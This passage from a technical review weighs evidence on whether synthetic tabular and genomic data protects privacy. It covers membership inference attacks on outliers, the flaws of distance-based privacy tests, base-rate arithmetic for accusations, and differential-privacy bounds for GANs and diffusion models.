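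Most real outliers are harder to recognise than patient 8, and a shadow-model attack takes too much computation to run on everyone in a large file. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) compute each real record's average distance to its nearest neighbours among the other real records, and attack the records with the largest averages. These were more vulnerable than records chosen by earlier researchers' ad hoc rules. In the table of eight, if distance is the number of columns that differ, patient 8's average distance to the three nearest neighbours is 2. Patient 4 comes next with 1.67, and patient 5 has 1. These distances are quick to compute, so a data holder has no good reason to test only random records.

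### Comparison with ordinary anonymization

Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with the kind of anonymized table it is meant to replace. They anonymized the table with a procedure described by England's National Health Service (NHS). The procedure groups categories, coarsens dates and places, deletes rows with rare values, caps numbers at the 95% quantile and enforces k-anonymity, here with k = 10.

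The anonymized Texas table protected outliers unevenly. Two of the five were likely to be deleted and had privacy gains of at least 0.8 under every attack. The other three had a gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. BayNet raised the gains of those three to at least 0.48 against the naive attack that had exposed them. But under the correlation attack, one outlier's gain fell from 1.0 in the anonymized table to 0.62 in BayNet's data.

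Synthetic data was less useful, but how much less depended on the task. A classifier that predicted patients' risk of dying was right 72.2% of the time when trained on 1,000 real records, 70.5% when trained on anonymized records and 68.0% when trained on BayNet's synthetic ones. Simple averages were far less accurate, with a mean accommodation charge of between 9,000 and 11,000 dollars in the real tables and between 218,000 and 232,000 in BayNet's. This was largely because Stadler and colleagues had set the range of each column from another year's data, so that a patient with an extreme value would not reveal their presence by widening it. When they took the ranges from the real table instead, BayNet's error fell from about 215,000 to 9,000 dollars, but three of the five outliers lost most of their protection.

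They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable for anyone who studies rare cases, because a researcher looking for fraud or unusual illnesses needs the same signal that reveals an outlier. In one test, they measured how much adding an outlier to the training data changed a classifier's predictions for five similar patients. With both real and anonymized data, the chance of a correct prediction changed by at least 0.3 for four of the five. With BayNet's synthetic data, it never changed by more than 0.15. The outlier made these predictions worse, but its influence had mostly gone.

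Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than ordinary anonymization, and that its effects are harder to predict. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. In their results, BayNet improved protection for three of five outliers and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, a trade-off many data holders would accept.

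### The 2024 reply

Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the code and disputed most of these conclusions in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*. Their main objection concerns false alarms. When the target is absent from the game, a random record replaces it, and they say that the random tables of 1,000 rows contained no other outliers. The attack classifier could therefore win by detecting whether the table had any outlier. In practice, another unusual patient could produce the same signal.

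They tested this by changing the synthetic datasets the attacker saw. They used BayNet to generate 150 from tables with the target and 150 from tables with a different outlier. The attack often mistook the other outlier for the target, so its false positive rate rose and the privacy gain increased considerably.

The objection holds for real attackers, and how much it matters in the malaria example depends on how common malaria is. If one hospital patient in 10,000 has malaria, only about 10% of 1,000-row tables without patient 8 would contain a case, so an attacker who sees malaria in the synthetic file can be fairly confident about patient 8. If one patient in 500 has it, about 86% of those tables would contain a case, and the attacker learns very little about patient 8. A person's protection depends on how many similar people there are in the population, not just in the table.

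But the new test overcorrects. It puts another outlier in every table that lacks the target, which is like assuming that every hospital has a malaria patient. Sarmin and colleagues also left the attacker's training unchanged, so the test shows that the attack fails when its classifier has never had to tell one outlier from another. An attacker who expected other outliers would include them in the shadow models' training data and might do better.

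Sarmin and colleagues' evidence that the original tables lacked outliers is also weak. By the 95% rule, a random table of 1,000 rows should have about 50 outliers in each numerical column, so the tables can at most have lacked equally extreme ones. They point to the averages, but the average accommodation charge in the population was $10,049, in the middle of the range that Stadler and colleagues report for their real tables.

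How the game should be designed also depends on what it is meant to measure. It should include other outliers if the aim is to measure a realistic attacker's success. To measure the effect of one person's decision to take part, it should compare releases with and without that person's record, as in the European regulators' draft test and in differential privacy. The original game is closer to the second aim.

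The reply is stronger on the comparison with anonymization. Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before anonymizing the table but not before training the generators, although the NHS procedure recommends capping for synthetic data too. Sarmin and colleagues capped them in both cases and ran their modified game. They counted how many of the five Texas outliers the attack could detect with a precision of 60%, a low threshold given that half the cases are members. The attack detected none in any of the synthetic data and between two and four in the anonymized tables, depending on k.

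Capping is partly responsible for this. A patient with enormous charges becomes one of the 5% of patients at the cap, so the holder protects that patient by editing the real row, as in ordinary anonymization. But the anonymized tables had the same capping and did worse, so generating new rows seems to have helped too.

Their broader comparison, in which they attacked classifiers trained on the released data rather than the data itself, is harder to trust. On the Texas data, BayNet did better than anonymization with k = 10 on both accuracy (72% against 65%) and the attacker's advantage (at most 0.71 against 0.78). But they also report an advantage of 0.75 for PrivBay with ε = 0.1, far above the limit of e^ε − 1, or about 0.105, that Yeom and colleagues proved. The PrivBay classifier was right only 23% of the time, so it had learned hardly anything about the patients. Either the software failed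 to meet its privacy guarantee, or the attack picked up some difference between members and non-members other than membership. In both cases, the figures are a poor basis for ranking methods.

Sarmin and colleagues also reject the finding that existing software for PrivBay and PATEGAN violated differential privacy, arguing that the tables with and without the target had different distributions. This objection fails because differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs in which only one has an extreme outlier.

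Two of the original conclusions still hold. Synthetic data can reveal that someone was in the real data without copying their record, and protection varies greatly from person to person. The claim that an attacker can identify outliers "with high confidence" holds only if few similar people exist in the population. The claim that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than anonymization does not hold as a general rule, but Sarmin and colleagues don't establish the opposite either. On each of their three datasets, at least one generator did better than anonymization, but they report that some did worse.

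### Genomes and small cohorts

Genomic data makes the outlier problem worse, because each record has so many columns that few records closely resemble another. *On Utility and Privacy in Synthetic Genomic Data* (Oprisanu, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2022) ran membership attacks on six generators of synthetic genomes. It used 1,000 positions on chromosome 13 where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. The three datasets covered 117 people in Utah, 120 in Beijing and 2,504 from 26 populations.

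The six generators were a statistical model of how chromosomes recombine between generations, a two-layer neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, two GANs, and two hybrids. The hybrids used the recombination model to produce extra training records for the Boltzmann machine and one of the GANs.

No generator did well on both usefulness and privacy throughout. The recombination model gave the most useful data for the small datasets but leaked more, even to an attacker who knew only part of the target's genome. The Boltzmann machine improved on both counts as the training data grew, which fits the idea of a growing crowd. Even where the synthetic data closely followed the real distribution, there were often individuals whom the attack could pick out. Oprisanu and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a given person's risk without fixing the training data and measuring it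 for everyone in it. (They also use a different scale for privacy gain, on which 0.5 is the maximum and 0.25 corresponds to guessing, so their numbers aren't comparable with those of Stadler and colleagues.)

Synthetic genomes can also leak information about relatives. Researchers use reference panels, which are collections of genomes, to fill in missing parts of other people's DNA data. *A resampling-based approach to share reference panels* proposes releasing synthetic panels, and acknowledges that if someone shares a long stretch of DNA with one, that could indicate that the person or a close relative was in the original. It plays down the harm because an attacker would already need the target's genetic data, and because being in a panel is sensitive only if its members share something sensitive, such as a disease. These points are reasonable for a general-purpose panel, but they offer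 little reassurance to members of a disease cohort.

Newer generators have the same problem. In *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models*, Belfiore, Passerat-Palmbach and Usynin (2025) used language models to generate profiles of genetic mutations. They then attacked the models by combining a standard membership attack with genomics-specific measures. Training with differential privacy made the attacks less successful. They also found that smaller models gave better protection on average, without losing much usefulness.

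In 2026, CanPath, Canada's largest population health cohort, publicized a test, run on its own data, of synthetic genomes from a generator called HAPNEST. *Synthetic Doesn't Mean Private* (Coleman, 2026) presents the test as a challenge to the common belief that synthetic data is a safe way to share health information. *How Do We Know Synthetic Data Is Protecting Privacy?* (Marra, 2026) describes a study of synthetic genomic data by Reem Al-Saidi, a collaboration between CanPath and the University of Windsor. Marra concludes from the study that privacy "has to be proven, not assumed".

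In a very small cohort, everyone is to some extent an outlier. *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) generated synthetic blood-clotting profiles from a study of 23 pregnant patients. In each of 40 random splits, the researchers gave the generator 15 real profiles to store and work from, held out the other 8, and generated a synthetic cohort. The median distance to the nearest synthetic profile was 10.7 for stored profiles and 15.4 for held-out ones, a difference an attacker could use to infer who was in the stored set. The researchers could move the synthetic profiles further from the real ones by changing a setting, but the data then reflected the relationships between measurements at different visits less accurately.

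### Whether generation redistributes risk

Zhao and colleagues generalize from these findings, arguing that synthetic data "redistributes" privacy risk instead of eliminating it. A generator is trained to fit the data as a whole, so it learns common patterns well but has few examples to learn from where records are sparse. Records of unusual people, who often belong to minorities, each carry more information, and the generator is more likely to memorize them than records of typical people, which blend into the common patterns. Making the generator more accurate can increase the risk, since it then reproduces the fine detail that attackers use.

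The evidence supports the claim that risk is uneven, but "redistributes" suggests that some people end up worse off, which depends on the alternative. Compared with publishing the real table, synthetic data left nobody worse off in the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, though the most exposed outlier did not benefit. Compared with an anonymized table, it gave one outlier in five less protection. Compared with publishing nothing, which is the realistic alternative for many hospitals, it raises everyone's risk, and outliers' risk the most. The last comparison probably matters most to patients, because companies often promote synthetic data as a way to share records that would otherwise not be shared.

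Zhao and colleagues partly blame research norms for the lack of attention to this problem. Their audit found unsupported privacy language in a substantial fraction of the synthetic-data papers at all three conferences, not only ICML 2025. The conferences ask authors to handle data responsibly but do not say what evidence a privacy claim needs. This criticism seems fair, but the audit can't show how many authors were actually relying on synthetic data for privacy. At NeurIPS, for example, nearly every paper contained privacy language, mostly because the conference requires an ethics statement.

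Zhao and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that synthetic data is a practical way to reduce people's exposure to real records, and that demanding a formal audit each time would be unrealistic. They accept this use and object only when researchers then treat it as evidence of privacy. The second is that synthetic data can reasonably be treated as less risky than the real data if nobody has found copied records or re-identified anyone. Zhao and colleagues agree that such results are informative but think people too often treat them as conclusive. The third is that researchers need only disclose what their synthetic data does and doesn't protect against. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a researcher who hasn't measured the risks can't say which ones the data reduces, or by how much.

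They propose that authors who use synthetic data only to reduce exposure should say so and need not justify it further. Authors who claim that it protects privacy would have to name the attacker they have in mind, say which risks they have not addressed, and give at least one kind of evidence, such as a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an attack, or a breakdown of risk by group.

This would improve on current practice, but the requirement for evidence is too weak to catch the problem that worries Zhao and colleagues most, because a single attack on randomly chosen records would satisfy it. Stadler and colleagues ran such a test alongside their attack on outliers, and it gave a privacy gain of about 1 for the same generators that left some outliers almost completely exposed. A standard that required results for the most isolated records, chosen by a method like the one in *Achilles'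 Heels*, would be stricter and take little more work to meet.

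## The view that the risk, when measured, is usually low

A third group agrees with the critics that generating new records does not guarantee privacy, but holds that the remaining risk is usually small. Several of its members work on health data or in the older field of database privacy. They argue that published attacks assume a more capable attacker than is realistic, and that the tests data holders routinely run before a release mostly find little risk.

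### Conditions for a real threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, examined 13 prominent membership attacks on classifiers. They set five conditions that an attack must meet before it threatens anyone's privacy in practice:

1. Membership must reveal something sensitive for certain. The training data must cover the whole population, the records that match what the attacker knows must all share one value of the confidential attribute, and the attacker's background knowledge must be plausible.
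2. The target model must not overfit. Its accuracy may be at most 10 percentage points higher on training records than on others.
3. The model must be good enough for real use, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
4. The false positive rate must be near zero, and at least 95% of the people the attack labels as members must be members, even if members make up only 10% of the candidates.
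5. The attack must be affordable. If it needs two or more extra models, such as shadow models, its cost counts as high.

None of the datasets covered a whole population, so under the first condition no attack could reveal an attribute with certainty. There were 61 attack-dataset pairs, but many of the original papers left out figures needed for the review.

| Condition | Assessed | Met |
|---|---|---|
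| No overfitting | 37 pairs | 10 |
| Competitive accuracy | 50 pairs | 12 |
| Reliable accusations | 51 pairs | 16 |
| Low or moderate cost | 13 attacks | 5 |

No attack met all four of these conditions on any dataset. For example, Carlini and colleagues' 2021 attack compares a model's confidence on a record with the confidence of shadow models trained with and without that record. Its claims that a record was in the training data were reliable on four of five datasets, but it needs 32 to 256 shadow models.

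The finding about overfitting is a fair criticism of attack research, because researchers often train the target model on a small part of the data and keep the rest for shadow models. This causes overfitting that a company would try to avoid.

The demand for certainty is harder to accept. Jebreel and colleagues describe a paradox: if the data cover only part of the population, the target can say that the matching record belongs to someone else, and if they cover everybody, membership is already known. But an insurer who is 80% sure that an applicant was in a cancer dataset may act without proof. The target's denial is also weak when the record has many columns, as a genome does, because nobody else's record matches it.

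The condition on computing requirements is too strict for tabular data. In *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026) timed a shadow-model attack on ten people's records against four kinds of generator. It took about 5 to 21 hours on one 20-core machine, which is feasible for many attackers.

Jebreel and colleagues leave generative models to future work and acknowledge that language and diffusion models memorize and leak training data. Their review is therefore only indirect evidence about synthetic data. But their calculations about false accusations apply to any membership attack.

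### How many accusations are right

Suppose 100,000 people could have been in a dataset and 1,000 of them were. An attack accuses someone when it labels that person as a member. If p is the share of members among the candidates, the share of accusations that are right (the precision) is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here p is 1%. With a true positive rate of 10%, the attack finds 100 members, and everything then depends on the false positive rate.

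| False positive rate | Members accused | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |

To reach the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one in 19,000 non-members.

The result also depends on what the attacker already knows. If the attacker has narrowed the candidates to a group in which half are members, the first attack, with its 1% false positive rate, is right 91% of the time. It is much less reliable for an attacker who has to search the general population.

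Critics of synthetic data therefore have to name a plausible p, the share of candidates who are members, and show that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by a large enough factor. For 95% precision, the factor is 19 if half the candidates are members, 171 if a tenth are, and about 1,900 if one in a hundred is. An AUC of 0.8 doesn't show this, and neither does a test with too few non-members to measure a small false positive rate.

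Stadler and colleagues' attack identified one outlier in more than 99.7% of rounds, with a false positive rate below 0.5%. Even if that person had only a 1% chance of being in the data, an attacker who concluded that they were in it would be right at least two times in three. This assumes that the rates hold outside the experiment, which Sarmin and colleagues dispute. For the randomly chosen records in Stadler and colleagues' study, the attack did no better than guessing, so it would not be useful however likely those records were to be in the data.

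### Distance to the closest record

The second argument for low risk relies on tests that data holders run themselves. The most common test measures how close the synthetic records are to the real ones, using each record's distance to the closest record (DCR) in the other dataset. If every column is categorical, this distance can be the number of columns in which the two records differ.

A small distance between synthetic and real records is weak evidence of a privacy leak by itself. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where real records cluster tightly, synthetic ones will fall close to them even if any one of those people is left out of the data. Many testers therefore set aside a holdout of real records from the same source that are not used to train the generator. *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues, 2023)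 describes how the holdout serves as a baseline. The dataset passes if the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than the holdout records are.

Suppose the hospital trains a generator on its eight patients, holds out four others and generates four synthetic rows.

| Row | Age | Smoker | Diagnosis | Distance to closest training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout A | 60s | no | lung disease | 1 |
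| Holdout B | 30s | no | fracture | 0 |
| Holdout C | 60s | yes | fracture | 1 |
| Holdout D | 30s | yes | heart disease | 1 |
| Synthetic A | 60s | yes | lung disease | 0 |
| Synthetic B | 60s | no | fracture | 1 |
| Synthetic C | 30s | yes | lung disease | 1 |
| Synthetic D | 60s | yes | malaria | 1 |

Both sets have an average distance of 0.75 and one exact match, so the synthetic data passes. If the generator had copied four training rows, every synthetic row would have had a distance of 0 and the data would have failed.

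*ReMIA* (2026) uses another version of the test, which counts how many training records are closer to a synthetic record than to a holdout record. A share well above 50% suggests a leak. In the example, patients 1 and 2 are closer to a synthetic row, patients 5 and 6 are closer to a holdout row, and the other four are tied. The share is 2 in 8, so the data passes this version too.

But synthetic row D lists malaria, which only patient 8 had. Neither version of the test detects this, because the training records closest to row D are those of patients 1, 2 and 3, who are also smokers in their 60s. Row D differs from patient 8's record in two of three columns.

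Companies often add two similar tests. The identical match share counts exact copies. The nearest neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the closest record by the distance to the second closest, which is supposed to give outliers more protection. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed twelve vendors and found that all used some test or filter of this general kind. Five did not offer differential privacy at the time.

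### Membership estimates for health data

Health researchers often use a test that imitates an attack more directly. El Emam, Mosquera and Fang (2022), in *Validating a membership disclosure metric for synthetic health data*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Split the real data into a training set and a holdout.
2. Train a generator on the training set and produce a synthetic dataset.
3. Build an attack dataset in which a share t of the records comes from the training set and the rest from the holdout.
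4. Label a record as a member if it differs from some synthetic record in at most h columns.
5. Compute the attack's F-1 score.

Earlier researchers had set t, the share of test targets who are in the training data, to 50%. El Emam and colleagues show that this misrepresents a real attacker, who samples targets from a population of N people, n of whom are in the training data. On average, n/N of the attacker's targets will be members, so t should be n/N. In their simulations, the test gave the same F-1 score as a real attack only at that value.

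They then compare the score F with that of an attacker who ignores the synthetic data and accuses everybody:

M = (F − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive), where F_naive = 2(n/N) / (1 + n/N)

They treat M as acceptable up to 0.2, a limit they took from earlier work. Every result on four test populations fell below it. On data from seven cancer trials, M ranged from −1.42 to 0.05, where a negative value means that the attack scored worse than accusing everybody. These are the kind of low numbers on which the sceptics' case rests. (All three researchers worked for Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company.)

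These results are less reassuring than they look, because on two of the four populations the test could hardly have found a leak. The tests set h to 5, but one population, a list of COVID-19 cases in Ontario, had only six columns. A person therefore counted as a match if they shared a single value with any synthetic record, and practically everyone did. The scores on this dataset are almost exactly those of an attacker who accuses everybody, and so are the scores on a Canadian health survey. On Washington State hospital records, where the matching rule was more selective, the published M was as high as 0.19.

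The threshold is also too lenient. In the attack on 100,000 candidates with a false positive rate of 0.01%, 91% of accusations are right. The attack's F-1 score is 0.18 and the naive score is 0.02, so M is 0.16 and the data passes. The F-1 score is low because the attack missed 900 members, but it still correctly identified 100.

M also depends on the choice of population. For a colon cancer trial, El Emam and colleagues defined the population as the 27,526 participants in similar trials. *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data* applied the same kind of metric to a colon cancer dataset, but used a population of 1,365,135, everyone living with colorectal cancer in the United States. Overestimating the population understates the risk, so El Emam and colleagues recommend using the smaller population when in doubt.

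A successful attack may also reveal little. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) note that the test draws its targets from the same population as the training data. If that population is people with HIV, the attacker already knows that every target has HIV, and membership reveals only that the person took part. To learn who has HIV, the attacker would have to search the general population, where members are much rarer and false accusations more common.

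### The kernel-density alternative

Pathak and colleagues replace the yes-or-no matching rule with a probability. They measure each real record's distance d to the closest synthetic record and fit one smooth curve (a kernel density estimate) to the distances of members and another to those of non-members. The height of a curve shows how common each distance is in that group. The probability that a record at distance d is a member is then

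P(member | d) = f_member(d) / (f_member(d) + f_non-member(d))

If a certain distance is nine times as common among members as among non-members, the formula gives a 90% probability of membership. But it assumes equal numbers of members and non-members. If only one in a hundred candidates is a member, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8%.

The main version of the test requires the real training data, so it is a tool for data holders. After a distance calculation that takes 30 to 90 minutes, it runs in seconds or minutes. Pathak and colleagues tried it on six generators and four datasets. These are some of the accuracies, where 50% is guessing:

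| Dataset | CTGAN | Variational autoencoder | Bayesian network | GAN with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive and other hospital care (MIMIC-IV) | 75.6% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 59.4% |
| UK census | 50.1% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 57.9% |
| Texas hospital stays | 84.0% | 78.3% | 97.5% | 71.0% |
| COVID-19 survey | 50.8% | 53.8% | 58.5% | 50.1% |

Across all 24 combinations, ten accuracies were below 55% and nine were above 70%. At face value, measured risk is low for some datasets and very high for others, which hardly supports a general claim that it is low. But some of the high figures look doubtful. Differential privacy should make an attack harder, yet on the census data the attack was more accurate against the protected GAN than against the unprotected CTGAN. The two halves of the data may have differed in some way other than membership.

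Pathak and colleagues also warn that averages can hide leaks. On the census data, they report true positive rates of at least 10% at a false positive rate of one in a million, even for a generator with an accuracy of 50%. The warning is right, but this example doesn't support it, because the test had about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure a rate of one in a million.

### Datasets that pass and still leak

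In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether passing a distance test means that membership attacks fail. They used three generators (independent columns, a Bayesian network and CTGAN) on each of three datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they picked the 100 most isolated real records and trained 1,000 shadow models per record. The attack counts how many synthetic records match the target on random subsets of columns. The distance test compares the 5th percentile of distances for the synthetic records with that for the holdout records.

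In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed the distance, exact-match and distance-ratio tests. In the worse of the other two, 12% of datasets failed at least one test. But in most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a large share of the targets, and at least 0.8 for some. In the two combinations where some datasets failed, the attack did equally well on the datasets that passed.

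Yao and colleagues then repeated the attack using the Bayesian network on all 1,000 people in one training set from the Adult census table, and every synthetic dataset passed.

| AUC of the attack | People |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 54 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 146 |
| Below 0.6 | 800 |

These results give both sides some support. Four people in five were close to fully protected, as the sceptics would expect, but the distance test did not reveal the 54 who were not.

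The most exposed person in the study was the only one in the Adult data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN produced that value in 92% of the synthetic datasets when this person's record was in the training data, and never when it was not. The synthetic records with the value were not the closest to the person's own record, because they differed in other columns. Outside the experiment, however, thousands of Dutch-born people live in the United States, so the value alone would show only that one of them was in the data.

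Yao and colleagues found similar failures with two kinds of diffusion model for tables. They trained ten models of each kind, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test. An attack that used only generated data found more than 5% of members in most datasets, and more than 10% in some, without any false alarms. An attack with white-box access found more than 20% in all ten datasets from one kind of model.

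These figures show leakage, but they don't meet the base-rate standard. The test used 200 non-members per dataset, and no false alarms among 200 people is compatible with an actual false positive rate of 1.5%. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, and an attack with that false positive rate finds 10% of members, only about 6% of the people it flags would be members. Ruling this out would have required many thousands of non-members.

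Distance measures also failed to predict attack success when used as a continuous scale. Boudewijn and colleagues, several of them at the synthetic-data company Aindo, had suggested that these measures would be reliable predictors, but Yao and colleagues found no such relationship. For the diffusion models, the strongest correlation was 0.47 and, contrary to expectation, datasets further from the training data were easier to attack. That may be chance, since there were only ten datasets.

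### Attacks through the test itself

A distance test can also create a leak that the synthetic data doesn't have. Some vendors that let customers generate their own datasets also show them the test scores for each. Ganev and De Cristofaro show that an attacker can use these scores to identify members with certainty. The attacker generates a dataset and asks for its identical match share, then adds the target's record and asks again. If the number of matches with the training data rises, the target is a member. The attack needs two queries and no shadow models, and its AUC was 1.00 against all five generators they tried. Three standard attacks on the same target, an outlier, scored between 0.51 and 0.95.

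Their second attack reconstructs whole records of outliers, without knowing anything about them in advance:

1. Generate a large sample and find the sparse regions, where outliers are likely to be.
2. Submit a candidate from such a region together with many copies of a common record whose distance is already known. The average score then reveals the candidate's own distance to the closest training record.
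3. Keep any candidate with a distance of 0, since it must be a real record.
4. Change the near misses one column at a time, keeping the changes that bring them closer, until the distance reaches 0.

For example, an attacker who generated a record of a smoker in their 90s with malaria would see a distance of 1. Changing "smoker" to "no" would reduce the distance to 0 and recover patient 8's record.

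The full attack recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers, depending on the generator and dataset. On the Adult table, the attack recovered at most 44% using generated candidates alone, and the column-by-column search raised this to between 78% and 95%. Training the generator with differential privacy did not help, even with ε = 0.1, because the test still compares every candidate with the real data and adds no noise to the results.

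The attack also worked on a generator that chose each column's value at random and so had learned almost nothing. On a small version of the Adult table, it recovered about 79% of all training records. The leak therefore comes from the scores, so the result is weak evidence about a synthetic file published without them. Ganev and De Cristofaro also tested an attacker who gets one synthetic dataset and one set of scores. On the small table, this attacker recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers, but only 13% to 32% of the guesses were right. The attacker recovered none on the other datasets. This result supports the sceptics in the case of a hospital that publishes one file with one test report.

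The obvious remedy is to hide the scores, but vendors use them to show customers that the data is private. Ganev and De Cristofaro reported the problem to two companies. One stopped offering its similarity filters alongside differentially private training, and the other added differential privacy as an option. (Ganev was working for a competing vendor, Hazy, at the time.)

### What distance tests can still detect

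Distance tests do catch copying. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) put real records into synthetic datasets and checked whether various privacy measures responded. Most did, roughly in proportion to the number of records inserted. Several of the researchers work for Aindo, but Yao and colleagues agree that distance tests can catch a dataset that consists mostly of copies. A failed holdout test is therefore a good reason not to publish a dataset.

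Even so, the tests can miss copied records that make up a small part of the data. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset of every outlier in the training data, imperceptibly altered, and one ordinary point repeated a huge number of times. It passed because the repeated point dominated the averages and percentiles. A synthetic dataset that reproduced the holdout would also pass, although releasing it would publish half of the real records.

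Some leading sceptics no longer rely on distance tests. Pilgram and colleagues, who include El Emam and Domingo-Ferrer, published recommendations from an expert panel that advises against using similarity alone to report privacy. The panel supports comparing F-1 scores with a naive attacker's, but it could not agree on 0.2 as the limit for M.

It also recommends measuring the risk to every record instead of choosing "vulnerable" ones in advance. The full test by Yao and colleagues supports this, because many of the people the attack exposed were not among the 100 most isolated. But the test needs 1,000 shadow models per person, so few data holders could run it on everybody. Testing a mix of isolated and randomly chosen records would be a reasonable compromise, since the random ones give a rough idea of how many exposed people the isolation score misses.

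## What can be proved about samples from an ordinary generator

The attacks and tests so far measure particular generators on particular datasets. Several researchers have asked whether random sampling alone provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy, without any noise added during training.

Randomness alone does not protect anyone. Suppose the hospital picks one of its m patients at random and publishes that patient's row. Patient 8's row comes out with probability 1/m if patient 8 is in the table and never otherwise. *Differentially Private Sampling from Distributions* (2022) notes that a differentially private algorithm cannot, in general, output one of its own records, and that producing even one sample from the right distribution privately takes some work. So any guarantee has to come from what the generator does to the data before it samples.

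### A guarantee for ordinary GANs

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2021), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved that the output of an ordinary GAN satisfies a weak form of differential privacy. The holder trains the GAN on m real records, publishes n synthetic ones and keeps the model. The proof needs three assumptions:

- The discriminators must be able to express the difference between any two generators. More exactly, take the probabilities that two generators give to a record. The logarithm of their ratio must be a weighted sum of discriminator outputs. This holds, for example, if the generators are invertible networks and the discriminators have two more layers.
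- A discriminator's output must stay between −B and B for some fixed number B, and reversing its sign must give another allowed discriminator.
- A small change in a discriminator's parameters must change its output only slightly.

These conditions are mild for some networks, but they exclude the worst case in the hospital example. If a generator can output malaria only when patient 8 is in the table, the ratio of malaria's probability with the patient to its probability without is infinite, and no weighted sum of bounded outputs can equal the logarithm of that ratio.

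The proof compares two tables that differ in one patient, and the generators trained on them:

1. Swapping one patient in a table of m changes any discriminator's average output by at most 2B/m.
2. Training pushes each generator towards its table until no discriminator can tell them apart. Any discriminator's average on the synthetic records is then within a small error, τ/2, of its average on the table.
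3. The two generators are therefore close to each other. No discriminator's averages on them differ by more than 2B/m + τ.
4. By the first assumption, generators that no discriminator can separate must give similar probabilities to most records.
5. An attacker who sees n records has n times as much evidence as an attacker who sees one.

The result is (ε, δ)-differential privacy for any ε above zero, with δ just above

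n · Γ · (2B/m + τ) / (ε(1 − e^−ε))

Here Γ measures how complicated a combination of discriminators the first assumption requires. The full formula also has a small term for the chance that the random draws used in training are unrepresentative. If τ is negligible, δ grows in proportion to n/m.

### The ratio of synthetic to real records

Suppose one of the hospital's m = 10,000 patients has malaria. The last column of this table shows how often malaria would appear in the synthetic file if the hospital used the crude generator that draws each column independently.

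| Synthetic records (n) | Order of δ (n/m) | Chance that malaria appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |

A δ of 1 guarantees nothing, since every release satisfies it, including the real file. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the most common use of synthetic data, replacing a table with one of the same size. The crude generator doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but its leak grows at about the same rate for small n, so the ratio is not just the result of a loose bound.

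The constants matter too. The factor 1/(ε(1 − e^−ε)) is about 1.6 at ε = 1, but about 105 at ε = 0.1. If the other constants multiply to 1, generating just 100 synthetic records from 10,000 real ones gives a δ above 1 at ε = 0.1.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weak. They compare it with picking n of the m real records at random and publishing them unchanged, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = n/m. If 100 of 10,000 records are published this way, each patient has a 1% chance of being completely exposed. A δ of 0.01 permits this, so data holders normally want δ to be far smaller than 1/m. The formula allows a smaller δ in exchange for a larger ε, but reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million would require an ε of about 10,000, which is far too large to offer useful protection. Lin and colleagues conclude that a GAN needs differentially private training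 to give a meaningful guarantee.

The comparison is about the theorem's guarantee and doesn't show that GANs leak as much as a file of real records. Most of them presumably leak far less. But the rate can't be improved in general, because Lin and colleagues also prove that δ can't fall faster than 1/m for a single synthetic record and a very small ε.

The rate is so poor because the proof uses only the fact that the generator stays close to its training table. Sampling from the table itself would satisfy that condition perfectly, but it would publish real rows. A good generator should smooth over individual patients, but the proof doesn't account for any privacy this adds.

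The assumption that τ is negligible is the weakest part. With B = 1 and 10,000 patients, 2B/m is 0.0002, so the training error would have to be well below that for the n/m rate to be meaningful. If τ were 0.01, the formula would exceed 1 once the hospital had released 100 synthetic records (at ε = 1 and Γ = 1), and collecting data from more patients would not help. The error includes both the distance between the best available generator and the data, and how far training falls short of that generator. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows these quantities in practice.

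### The same rate for diffusion models

*On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models* (Wei, Kreačić and colleagues, 2023) proves the same n/m order for diffusion models that generate tables of categorical data, assuming the network has learned to undo the noise almost perfectly. The paper also constructs a table for which this rate is unavoidable. The table has many identical records and two copies of a different one, and the attacker tries to tell whether one of the two copies is missing. With ε = 0.04 and a single synthetic record, δ is at least about 1/(6m).

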